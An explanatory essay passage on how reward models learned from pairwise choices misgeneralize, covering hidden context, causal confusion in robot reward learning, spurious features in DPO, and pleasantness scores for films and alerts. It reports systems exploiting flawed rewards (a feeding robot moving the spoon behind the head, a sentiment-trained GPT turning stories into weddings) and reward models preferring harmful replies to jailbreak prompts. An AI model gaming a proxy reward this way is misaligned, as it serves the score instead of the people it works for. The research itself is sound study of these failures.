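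| | True rate of choosing fear | Prediction from films alone | Prediction from the pooled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Alerts and news | 12% | 73% | 61% |

The learner now underestimates the viewer's taste for horror films and still badly overestimates their taste for alarming alerts. Any positive weight gives the alarming alert the higher score, so an assistant with w = 0.44 sends the same alerts as one with w = 1.

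The pooled weight also depends on how often each kind of choice appears in the record. If film choices made up 62% of the record, the weight would be zero, and with a smaller share it would be negative. A viewer who watches films all winter and reads the news all summer would therefore appear to lose their taste for fear when they switch from films to news, although R stays the same.

### What hidden context does to a ranking

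In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what happens in general when a learner pools choices in this way. What they call hidden context can be the identity of the person choosing, their instructions, or the day of the week. Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their pooled choices mentions the grant less often. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

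Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the alternatives. It is named after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often. It also assumes that people always pick the better option in a given context, although random slips can be treated as another kind of hidden context.

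The Borda count ignores how much better or worse an option is. Consider a second viewer, also constructed, for whom fear is worth +1 on film evenings and −10 elsewhere. This viewer never makes a slip, and film evenings account for 80% of the choices. The frightening option wins 80% of comparisons and ranks first. Its average value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

while the quiet option is worth 0. An assistant that follows the ranking leaves the viewer worse off on average than one that never offers anything frightening.

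A comparison records which option won but not by how much, so a gain of 1 counts as much as a loss of 10. Suppose fear outside films is worth −2 to one viewer and −10 to another. If neither ever chose by mistake, they would leave the same record, even though the average value of fear is +0.4 for the first and −1.2 for the second. Any algorithm that learns only from the record must give both viewers the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the average values when context is hidden.

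Real people sometimes choose the option they like less, but they do so less often when the difference in value is larger. Their mistakes therefore give the learner a little information about how strongly they prefer one option to the other. If both viewers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, changing the value of fear outside films from −2 to −10 lowers the pooled weight only from 0.44 to 0.34, so a viewer who suffers five times as much from real fear as another looks nearly the same.

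The Borda count also depends on which other options are in the data, and this can produce the opposite mistake. In this constructed example, a person who enjoys horror with friends but not alone chooses among three films, and the learner has no data on who else is watching.

| Film | Value with friends (60% of evenings) | Value alone (40%) | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
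| Horror | +3 | −1 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Quiet | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Dull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The horror film has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the learner ranks the quiet film first because it always beats the dull one. Without the dull film in the catalogue, horror would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learner's ranking can differ from the ranking by average value even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair.

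They also identify a case in which hidden context does little damage. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learner still ranks the options by their average value. Choices about frightening films do not meet this condition, because context changes the value of the frightening option far more than that of the quiet one. They add that average value may not be the right answer when the hidden context is who is choosing, since a few people with extreme preferences could then decide the outcome for everyone. This is less of a concern when all the choices belong to one viewer, who bears both the gain and the loss.

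The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some people were asked to pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on all of it, leaving out which instruction applied to each choice. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

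| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt | Agreed with people about which reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Like the learner with the pooled film record, the pooled model did worse at each task than the model trained for that task alone. (The paper's title refers to the remedy it proposes, which is to learn a spread of possible values for each option.)

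### Reward models that pass their tests and fail in use

Experiments with simulated robots showed that a neural network trained on plenty of data can make the same mistake as a learner with only one feature, even though the network, like real reward models, takes in far more information. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave a robot arm three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a predefined true reward, so the researchers could check what the reward model had learned.

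They first trained an expert robot on the true reward, then made it act at random some of the time to produce a range of good and bad attempts. They used the true reward to judge which of two attempts was better, and trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons. They then trained a new robot for a million steps to score highly on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
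|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The problem was in the reward models, not the robots' skill. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad robot a higher score than the good one. In the feeding task, for example, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 and the competent robot scored 124.

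Tien and colleagues traced the feeding error to a confusion much like the one between f and fc. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The comparisons therefore fit both the distance between spoon and mouth, which is what mattered, and the signed difference in their positions, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and continues behind the head. The two agree as long as the spoon stays in front. The model relied on the signed difference, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

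This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanied the cause of people's preferences. Here it leads to reward misgeneralization, where the learned reward is accurate for the kind of comparisons it came from but wrong in the situations where the system uses it. A related failure, goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the reward is right throughout training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes the standard example, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent rewarded for getting the coin may learn to run to the right instead.

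In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the pieces of food on the spoon, which the preferences depended on. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as it brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot therefore didn't need information about the food to feed someone, but the reward model needed this information to learn what the comparisons were about. Similarly, an assistant could write a good health alert without any information about film evenings, but it can't learn from film choices what the viewer wants from an alert.

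Fear and context matter in combination, as did several of the quantities in the scratching task, which affected the true reward only together. The model received everything that determined that reward, but it did not learn the combination until the researchers supplied a ready-made feature for "scratched".

Chen and colleagues found that a few counterexamples may not keep a learner from mistaking a misleading pattern for the goal. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent has to fetch a key, and most keys are yellow during training. In others, the goal is usually in the same place. These patterns held 90% of the time, yet standard preference learning still often rewarded the pattern instead of the goal. The results come from five runs per task and vary widely between runs.

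### The same problem in language models

These robot studies did not involve fear, and neither do the more recent studies of language models. Applying their results to the viewer is an inference from the structure of the problem. That structure is common. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models often favour replies for their length, formatting or confident tone, because these features correlated with people's choices in the training data.

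In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed why this happens in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. They call a feature spurious if it does not affect what people want. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that such a feature generally gets a nonzero weight if it is more common in the preferred options or tends to accompany a feature that people do care about. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not remove that weight.

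Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Only price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in training these correlated almost perfectly with irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that in a separate experiment with a simpler network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 comparisons to 128,000.

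The analogy with horror is imperfect, because lobby size never matters in the hotel task, whereas fear is part of what the viewer wants from a film. Moya and colleagues reduce the weight of spurious features by adding pairs of equally good options and labelling the winner at random. Applied to the viewer's choices, this remedy would teach the learner that a frightening option and a calm one are equally good. That would push the weight on fear towards zero, when it should be positive for films and negative for health alerts.

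Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a case that is closer in this respect, because both features affected the reward. They scored chatbot replies for truthfulness and for how well they followed instructions, and defined the better reply by a weighted sum of the two scores. As the correlation between the scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. A model can learn what each feature contributes only if the two vary separately often enough in its training data, and in a record of film choices fear always occurs together with fiction.

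They also point out that preference data often comes from people who write their own requests and then judge the answers, so the same hidden aim shapes both the request and the judgment. Film choices have this problem too. Viewers decide when to browse the horror menu, so the record only includes choices they made when they were in the mood for horror.

A large reward model can distinguish a film synopsis from a reminder about a blood test, and it may have learned from earlier training on ordinary text that patients dislike being alarmed. But the film choices contain no evidence on whether the difference between films and medical reminders matters to this viewer, so the model's behaviour will depend on its earlier training and on how the developer then trained it.

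Earlier training does not always prevent a narrow lesson from spreading. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models given further training on comparisons that favored harmful advice in a narrow area. Two models built on Llama then preferred harmful advice in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from other areas, whereas harmless extra training had no such effect. Teaching the underlying language model the same preferences changed it much less. The experiment differs from the film case because its training data rewarded bad advice from the start, while the viewer's film choices are sensible.

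Assistants can make a similar mistake without any change to their weights, by storing a preference as a note and using it at the wrong time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalized assistants, calls this over-personalization. Its examples include a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with a memory retrieve even completely irrelevant notes, and then pay more attention to them than to the question. An accurate note that the viewer enjoys being scared could still spoil a health alert if the assistant used it there.

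### Why more film choices cannot reveal the error

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out of its training. For the learner with w = 1, these would be more film choices. It always guesses that the viewer will choose the frightening film, and it is right 73% of the time. A model with the viewer's true reward function would make the same guesses with the same confidence, so no number of film choices can distinguish the two models.

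On alerts, the true model's best guess is right 88% of the time. The fear-only learner's is right only 12% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even a test that includes some alerts can miss the problem if it reports a single average. If one comparison in 50 is about an alert and the rest are about films, the fear-only learner scores 71.9% and the true model 73.4%, a gap that most developers would ignore. In practice, two of the reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* came to prefer harmful advice but lost less than 5.5 points overall, and still scored higher than an unmodified reward model built on a different language model.

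Pooling the choices from both settings also hides the error. When the record is 80% films and 20% alerts, the learner is right in 61% of comparisons, while a model that knew the context would be right in 76%. A developer who doesn't know that context is missing has no reason to expect 76%, and would naturally conclude from the 61% that the viewer has a mild taste for fear and is somewhat inconsistent, when the viewer actually has clear and opposite preferences in the two settings.

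High test accuracy is not even a reliable way to choose between reward models. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 98.5%. They found that training a robot on a flawed reward pushes it towards situations that were rare or absent in the comparisons, such as an arm spinning at high speed, where the reward model's scores are too high. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between the model's predictive performance on its training distribution and on whatever the optimized system produces. The film-trained assistant would show this gap even on an ordinary task such as writing a health alert, because its training comparisons covered only films.

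A few choices between alerts would reveal the error. If the viewer picks the calm alert five times out of five, that result has a probability of 53% under the true model and 0.14% under the fear-only learner's model.

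## Why scores of pleasant feeling misread these choices

A developer who sees how poorly film choices predict what a viewer wants from health alerts might stop using choices and measure feelings instead, as the second assistant in the constructed example does. Its valence-based proxy keeps the alerts calm but rules out every horror film, even if the viewer often picks them.

### How to build a pleasantness score

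In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) aimed to predict from a video alone how pleasant people would find it. To build their dataset, Video to Valence, they collected 26,670 clips from Reddit and Instagram, each about 14 seconds long, and removed the sound. Paid annotators judged which of two clips was more pleasant, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine annotators agreed.

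The researchers trained video models to score each clip, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model. But a reward model learns which option people preferred, while these models learned which clip people called more pleasant. The best model identified the more pleasant clip in 86.7% of new pairs, but in only 63.4% without earlier training on videos of human actions.

Mazeika and colleagues treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing. They saw little point in comparing joyful clips with frightening ones, because joy is "preferable to fear for most people". That assumption is fair in most situations, and the example viewer would agree with it when it comes to blood tests. But some of the clips came from the Reddit forums "creepyvideos" and "HorriblyDepressing", whose members presumably go there to feel uneasy or sad.

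The researchers' labeling method also hides people with unusual tastes. If 60% of people find a comedy clip more pleasant than a ghost clip and 40% find the opposite, the chance that at least eight of nine random annotators agree is only 7%, so the pair will probably drop out of the dataset. If 95% find the comedy clip more pleasant, the chance is 93%. A model trained on the remaining pairs learns mainly from comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees. The instructions make this worse by asking annotators which clip *other* annotators would find more pleasant.

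The instructions also suggested that uncertain annotators imagine standing next to the person holding the camera. An annotator who does this for a video of a shark attack judges what it would be like to be near the shark, which removes the protective frame. For staged scenes, the instructions advised judging how pleasant the scene was to observe. Some labels may therefore describe fear at a safe distance and others fear up close, and the model has no information about which is which, so this is another case of hidden context.

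Mazeika and colleagues wanted to find out how well video models could predict feelings, and did not intend the scores for a real recommender. They warn that their mostly American annotators do not represent other cultures or any particular individual, and they discourage deploying any system based on the labels.

### Newer systems that score feelings

General-purpose models can now rate a film's valence, or how positive or negative it is, without special training. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to move a joystick up as three short cartoons became more positive and down as they became more negative. Three models that accept both images and text rated single frames from the same cartoons. The correlation between a model's valence ratings and the human ratings averaged 0.434 after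 the researchers shifted the timing to get the best match. The models' ratings generally agreed more with each other than with the human ratings.

Huang and colleagues also excluded the 20% of raters who agreed least with the others. This is a sensible way to remove careless raters, but it could also remove anyone who enjoys what upsets everyone else. In a follow-up, *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), the same team found a correlation of 0.740 between one model's smoothed ratings and human ratings of a ten-minute clip from *Despicable Me*. They recommend using model ratings to complement human ratings, not replace them. The models were small, and larger ones might follow human ratings more closely.

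Chatbot developers have gone further and used predicted feelings as a reward. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of dialogue systems for emotional support, lists a 2020 system whose reward was the predicted improvement in the user's sentiment. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced the user with a second language model that played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. This simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100.

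Training raised the chatbot's average score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with simulated users of the same kind. The chatbot praised and empathized with users much more often but still rarely gave advice, which may suit someone who wants comfort. The score covers more than cheerful wording, because the simulated user also judges replies against its own goals. But the reward is a prediction of how the user feels, and the chatbot's instructions described its goal as improving a friend's mood or becoming closer to them.

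None of these systems was built to recommend horror films. They do show that a developer could now build the second assistant fairly easily.

### A viewer who seems to choose at random

Suppose the second assistant has a record of the viewer's film choices, but its pleasantness score fixes the value of fear at −2. All it can learn from the choices is β, which measures how reliably the viewer picks the better option. The quiet film is worth 0, so the assistant expects the viewer to pick the horror film with probability

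P(horror) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β))

| β | Predicted rate of choosing horror |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 73% |

The viewer picks horror 73% of the time, which requires β = −0.5. A negative value would mean that the viewer prefers quiet films but tends to pick the film they like less. Models of choice normally require β to be zero or more, so the best allowed fit is β = 0, and the assistant concludes that the viewer chooses at random.

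This conclusion prevents the assistant from learning anything from the film record. When β = 0, every reward function gives every choice a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's beliefs about fear unchanged, no matter how many times the person chooses horror.

Misreading the film choices can also affect what is learned from other choices. When the film and alert choices are pooled, the viewer picks the frightening option 61% of the time, and the best unrestricted value of β is −0.22. The restricted learner again estimates β as zero, so it learns nothing from the alerts either, although the viewer's choices there fit its assumptions perfectly. With a separate β for each setting, it would model the viewer as sensible about blood tests and random about films.

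Ordinary film choices can reveal this mistake, though they can't reveal the mistake of the assistant that learned only from films. The pleasantness score always ranks the quiet film higher, so it wrongly predicts 73% of the viewer's choices. But a developer who trusts the score may take the mismatch as evidence that people choose badly.

More film choices cannot settle which explanation is right. The predictions depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so a β of −0.5 with a reward of −2 gives the same predictions as a β of 1 with a reward of 1. The model therefore predicts the same choices for someone who dislikes fear and tends to pick the worse film as for someone who likes fear and tends to pick the better one. A developer has to decide between these explanations on other grounds, most obviously audiences' own accounts of what they feel and want.

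### Fear and pleasure in one number

Those accounts often describe mixed feelings, which a single score cannot represent. In Andrade and Cohen's experiment 3A, horror fans averaged 45 out of 100 for fear and 28 for happiness. Subtracting fear from happiness gives −17, the same score as a mildly uneasy person in a waiting room would get with a fear of 17 and no happiness. The subtraction also assumes that one point of fear cancels one point of happiness, which the experiment did not test.

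Mazeika and colleagues found that a fuller description of feelings predicts pleasantness much better. They had a second dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, in which about 13 annotators per clip reported which of 27 emotions they felt and how strongly. A simple model that used only the amount of joy picked the more pleasant clip in 51% of pairs, barely better than guessing. With all 27 emotions it reached 89.6%. (Pairs that joy could easily separate may have been scarce, because the researchers had looked for informative comparisons.)

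Even this model adds up the emotions, giving each a single weight that is low for unpleasant emotions. It has no term for fear felt together with excitement, so it has the same gap as the film learner that lacked the product fc. Annotators also watched the clips separately, so a clip that evoked both fear and amusement may have frightened some people and amused others.

Measuring pleasure more accurately could correct some of the proxy's errors, but not all of them. If Studt is right that fear need not be unpleasant, a horror fan may find the whole experience pleasant, and an accurate measure of that fan's pleasure would give the film a positive score. This is a good reason not to predict one person's pleasure from the average viewer's response or from the mere presence of fear. But even an accurate measure would misread the choices of audiences who say that a film felt bad and was worth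 seeing anyway.

### Feelings during a film and judgments afterwards

Pleasantness scores usually describe a moment, whereas people often judge a film after they know how it ends. Suppose the five acts of a tragedy have pleasantness scores of +1, 0, −1, −2 and −2, an average of −0.8. Cutting the last act raises the average to −0.5, and replacing it with a reconciliation worth +2 raises it to 0. Both changes are improvements by this measure, but the scores don't show whether the audience would be glad of either.

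Scoring only the final moment does not help, because the original tragedy then gets −2 and the rewritten version +2. Wang and colleagues' chatbot reward also depends on the user's emotion at the end. Applied to films, it would score a terrifying story with a happy ending higher than a tragedy that leaves people in tears. *MICA* (2026), a later training method for emotional support, combines progress at each turn with later gains, but its rewards still depend on how the user's state changes during the conversation.

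Bartsch, Appel and Storch (2010), in *Predicting Emotions and Meta-Emotions at the Movies*, asked cinema audiences how they judged their own feelings. They recruited 119 people at a German multiplex who already planned to see either *The Omen*, a horror film about a boy who turns out to be the Antichrist, or *United 93*, a drama about one of the planes hijacked on September 11, 2001. After the film, each person recalled a scene that had moved them strongly and rated, from 1 to 5, the emotions they had felt during it and what they thought of having those emotions. Psychologists call these evaluations meta-emotions.

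| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Negative emotions (sadness, anger, fear, disgust, contempt) | 2.40 |
| Positive emotions (joy, amusement, contentment) | 1.42 |
| Ambivalent emotions (fascination, surprise, interest, being moved) | 2.90 |
| Enjoyment of the emotions ("I like this feeling") | 2.98 |
| Acceptance of the emotions ("There is nothing wrong with feeling the way I did") | 4.09 |

More than two thirds of the audience scored below 1.5 for positive emotions. A proxy based on joy, amusement and contentment would give these people's evening a low value. Yet they strongly accepted their feelings and were, on average, neutral about whether the feelings had been enjoyable.

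Bartsch and colleagues argue that meta-emotions can reconcile these choices with the idea that people seek pleasure, because a person can feel good about feeling bad. In their data, ambivalent emotions were associated with negative emotions and with both kinds of favourable evaluation, but their link to positive emotions was weak and could be due to chance. They take this to suggest that fascination and being moved partly reflect a positive view of negative feelings, but acknowledge that the words "fascinated" and "moved" may also just describe intense emotion.

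On average, the audience rated their enjoyment as neutral. This is a problem for the idea that people chose these films for the pleasure of having such feelings, since one might then expect a clearly positive rating. But enjoyment of one intense scene may not represent enjoyment of the whole film, and the study did not ask people whether they would choose it again. Bartsch and colleagues collected every rating after the film, so they could not measure how opinions changed between the scene and the end.

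One result suggests that accepting negative feelings is different from enjoying them. People who said they generally seek strong emotions reported more negative feelings than other viewers and were more accepting of them, but did not enjoy them more. An assistant that looked only for enjoyment would miss these differences.

### Tears as harm

A camera can record viewers' facial expressions during a film without anyone having to question them, and researchers have used expressions as rewards for years. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used people's facial reactions to improve a program that draws sketches. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey of methods in which people help train machines, describes a system that gave a happy face a value of 1 and a sad face 0 or −1. It objects that a face alone does not identify an emotion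 and that the signal may arrive late.

More accurate emotion recognition would not solve the problem with tragedy. A viewer who cries at the end of a play really is sad, and a system that scores sadness at −1 would count this as harm, even though the playwright intended it.

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) presents a system that learns directly which facial reactions accompany good or bad results, without naming emotions. Such a system could in principle learn that tears in a theatre are a good sign, but its mapping from reactions to results does not depend on the situation, so it would count the same tears equally in a hospital. The method was designed for a machine performing a task in front of an observer, where a frown probably means that something went wrong.

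Training a machine on such a score changes what it produces. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) describes chatbots whose rewards included the sentiment of users' messages and signs of laughter. All of them learned to use more cheerful and supportive language. In a more extreme case, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a version of GPT too hard on a model of positive sentiment. Whatever story a user began, the program steered it towards a wedding party. It usually made the transition plausible, but at least once it just started a new section about a wedding.

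A program trained this way would learn to replace a tragedy's sad events with happy ones. If a funeral scores −2 and a wedding scores +2, the program gains 4 points by replacing the funeral with a wedding, and the score doesn't measure what the story loses.

Stories by current language models also tend to be pleasant, though the reason is less clear. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites work in which model-written stories were uniformly positive and low in arousal compared with human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that, in a collection of science fiction, relationships between characters were more positive and less dramatic when models wrote the stories. Reward models may reinforce this tendency. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing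 reward models were much worse at picking the better story when a person wrote it and a language model wrote the alternative.

This evidence is indirect, because ordinary reward models learn from preferences, not pleasantness labels. These models might give model-written stories higher scores because of their style. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variation in the sentiment of summaries by 30–40%. Training can apparently make text emotionally flatter as well as happier, and either change would make a tragedy worse.

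### Testing three repairs

**Separate scales for good and bad feelings.** Recording fear and happiness separately preserves the difference between the fan at a film and the uneasy person in the waiting room. The assistant still needs to combine the two scores, but it can learn from choices how much weight to give each. With the average scores for horror fans, a horror film has positive value if a point of happiness counts more than 45 / 28 ≈ 1.6 times as much as a point of fear.

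If a fan's choices suggest a ratio of 2, the film is worth 2 × 28 − 45 = +11. An alarming alert that causes the same fear and no happiness is worth −45. The assistant therefore recommends the film and writes a calm alert, avoiding both errors in the constructed example without any record of context. For people who avoid horror, whose happiness averaged 3.8 and fear 53, the same ratio gives about −45, so the assistant would not recommend the film to them.

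This works well when pleasure accompanies the fear, but less well for Bartsch and colleagues' audience. With the bottom of the scale counted as zero, the audience's positive emotions (joy, amusement and contentment) averaged 0.42 and their negative emotions 1.40. The positive emotions would have to count more than three times as much as the negative ones to make the recalled scene worthwhile.

Counting fascination and being moved as positive would correct the total, since those ambivalent emotions averaged 1.90 above the bottom of the scale. But a report of a real disaster can also be fascinating and moving, so an assistant that counted these feelings as positive might again lead the morning's news with the grimmest story. Which words count as positive can also affect experimental results. Andrade and Cohen's first questionnaire counted "excited" as positive, which may be one reason they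 found positive feelings in horror fans while Bartsch and colleagues found few.

Researchers on emotional support have started to separate goals in a similar way. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against keeping the same priorities throughout a conversation, because a person may want reassurance first and practical guidance later. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot one reward for emotional relief and another for what they call cognitive growth, which covers reframing a problem and planning what to do. With simulated users, their chatbot averaged 79.1 across the two outcomes, compared with 66.9 for Wang and colleagues' method.

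Their rule for combining the rewards would need to change before it could handle fiction. It gives more weight to soothing when the user's arousal is very high or very low, so it would favour calming a horror fan most strongly during the best scene. When one reward rises and the other falls, it gives each half the weight. A tragedy that lowered someone's mood by 10 points and increased their understanding by 6 would score −2. Bo and colleagues designed the rule for people in distress, for whom a bias towards comfort makes more sense.

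A rating given after the work ends can take the ending into account and lets a viewer say that a painful film was worth it. The constructed tragedy could then score higher than its cheerful rewrite. But the answer depends on when someone asks. A viewer may leave the cinema delighted and then lie awake, and many of the students in Martin's review reported disturbed sleep after frightening films. Asking again the next day would catch some of this.

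A later rating also combines the experience with its results. Someone might hate receiving an alarming reminder but later be grateful for it because it got them to take a blood test that found a problem. Their gratitude would be relevant to designing health alerts, but it would be poor evidence that they enjoy fear.

To rate whether the feeling was welcome, the assistant asks, "Were you glad to feel frightened?" The example viewer would say yes after a film they chose and no after an alert. This question comes closest to measuring the value that a pleasantness score leaves out.

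The question must be worded precisely, because people can accept a feeling without wanting it. A mourner at a real funeral may see nothing wrong with feeling grief and still not want another funeral. That grief would probably also score high on Bartsch and colleagues' acceptance scale. It would be better to ask whether the person wanted the feeling in that situation, and perhaps whether they would choose it again. The assistant would need to ask this after alerts as well as after films.

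Asking people also works only if they answer. In the 2019 chatbot study, the researchers told users to vote on individual replies, but users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. The researchers saw this as a reason to learn from sentiment instead. But for an assistant that already has plenty of film choices to learn from, a few answers about welcome and unwelcome fear could be more useful than thousands of automatic readings of a viewer's face.

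### Pleasantness as a check on watch time

The case for measuring pleasantness is strongest when the alternative is measuring engagement, usually through clicks and watch time. Mazeika and colleagues point out that recommenders rely on such measures because they are easy to collect, and that envy and anger can keep people watching without doing them any good. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone could take cheap pills that give no pleasure but are highly addictive. Each new craving is a preference that the next pill satisfies, so a system built only to satisfy as many preferences as possible would recommend the pills.

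Watch time cannot distinguish a horror fan from someone who watches compulsively and wishes they could stop, and neither can pleasantness scores if both viewers report mostly unpleasant feelings. But a low pleasantness score gives the developer a reason to find out which kind of viewer this is, whereas watch time alone would count both as successes.

The score is more useful for comparing two versions of a recommender than for judging one person's evening. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 viewers, 100 horror fans watch films that score −2 under either version. Everyone else scores 0 under the old version, so its average is −0.2. The new version increases watch time by showing 300 of the other viewers clips that make them angry. Those viewers score −1, which lowers the average to −0.5. The horror fans contribute −0.2 to both averages, so the fall of 0.3 comes entirely from the clips that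 made people angry.

The average would also fall if the new version had introduced 150 people to horror films they loved. The developers would need to see which titles caused the change and talk to some of the people who watched them.

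## Choices of distressing content that the chooser regrets

Some people watch footage of car crashes every night and wish they didn't. The example viewer, by contrast, wants fear in a chosen film but not in a health alert, so an assistant that knew the context would predict that viewer's choices correctly and could safely act on them. The assistant could also learn to predict exactly when the crash watchers will click on a video, but recommending one would serve them badly because they would rather not watch crashes in any context.

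### Curiosity about violence

People may watch crash footage partly out of morbid curiosity, the interest in violence and death that predicted enjoyment of horror clips in Kiss and colleagues' study. *Choosing the negative* (Oosterwijk, 2017) tested how often people act on this curiosity when they could easily avoid the unpleasant option. Students in Amsterdam saw two small pictures for two seconds and pressed a key to choose one, which then filled the screen for four seconds. In the last study, they chose between short descriptions instead. The table gives the percentage of trials in which students chose the negative picture over a neutral one.

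| Negative picture | Pilot | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scene of violence, death or harm | 70% | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Close-up of an injury or dead body | 53% | 43% | 36% | 35% |
| Threatening animal | 47% | 35% | 39% | Not tested |

In the pilot and Study 1, many neutral pictures showed things like household items, so students may have picked the violent scenes because those scenes showed people. Studies 2 and 3 used closely matched neutral scenes, such as people waiting at a bus stop, and students still chose the violent scenes more than half the time. The 58% in Study 2 was only weak evidence of a preference, however. Students did not prefer the violent scenes to pleasant ones, choosing them 43% and 47% of the time. Choices also varied widely between students, as some never chose a negative picture and others always did.

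Students who found a type of negative picture more interesting generally chose it more often. How intense they found the pictures made no detectable difference to their choices, which is evidence against thrill-seeking as their motive. Oosterwijk suggests that a violent scene between people makes viewers wonder what happened and what comes next, and that the answers may help them deal with similar situations. Someone who looks at such a scene for that purpose may have no reason to regret it.

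In a follow-up, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 54 people. Half of them read descriptions of violent and pleasant scenes and chose whether to see each picture or a blurred version. Each person in the other half saw the same series as one of the choosers, without choosing. The choosers chose to see 80.6% of the violent scenes and 94.8% of the pleasant ones. The figure for violent scenes may be too high for people in general, because the researchers excluded five people who chose few pictures, and boredom in the scanner may have led the others to choose more.

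The striatum, a brain region involved in anticipating rewards such as money, was more active when people chose a violent scene based on a description than when they read the same description without a choice. The difference was larger for violent scenes than for pleasant ones. Oosterwijk and colleagues relate this to the distinction between wanting, the motivation to get something, and liking, the pleasure it brings. They describe morbid curiosity as a conflict in which people want information that they do not expect to like.

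They caution against concluding that the violent pictures were rewarding, since the striatum is involved in much besides reward. The violent descriptions were also more arousing, and part of the difference came from unusually low striatum activity in the people who had no choice. The study did not measure liking, and neither study asked whether people regretted looking. People can want something they don't like and still be content, on reflection, to have chosen it. Many of the cinemagoers Bartsch and colleagues surveyed may have felt this way about their evening.

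### What a choice rate leaves open

The students in Study 3 chose violent scenes over neutral ones 67% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a difference in value of ln(0.67 / 0.33) = 0.71. But the number may combine endorsed value, v, with momentary pull, m, an attraction that the person feels at the time but does not stand behind later:

P(violent scene) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + m)))

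Three constructed people would all choose the violent scene equally often.

| Person | v | m | v + m | Rate of choosing the violent scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glad to have looked | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Indifferent afterwards | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 67% |
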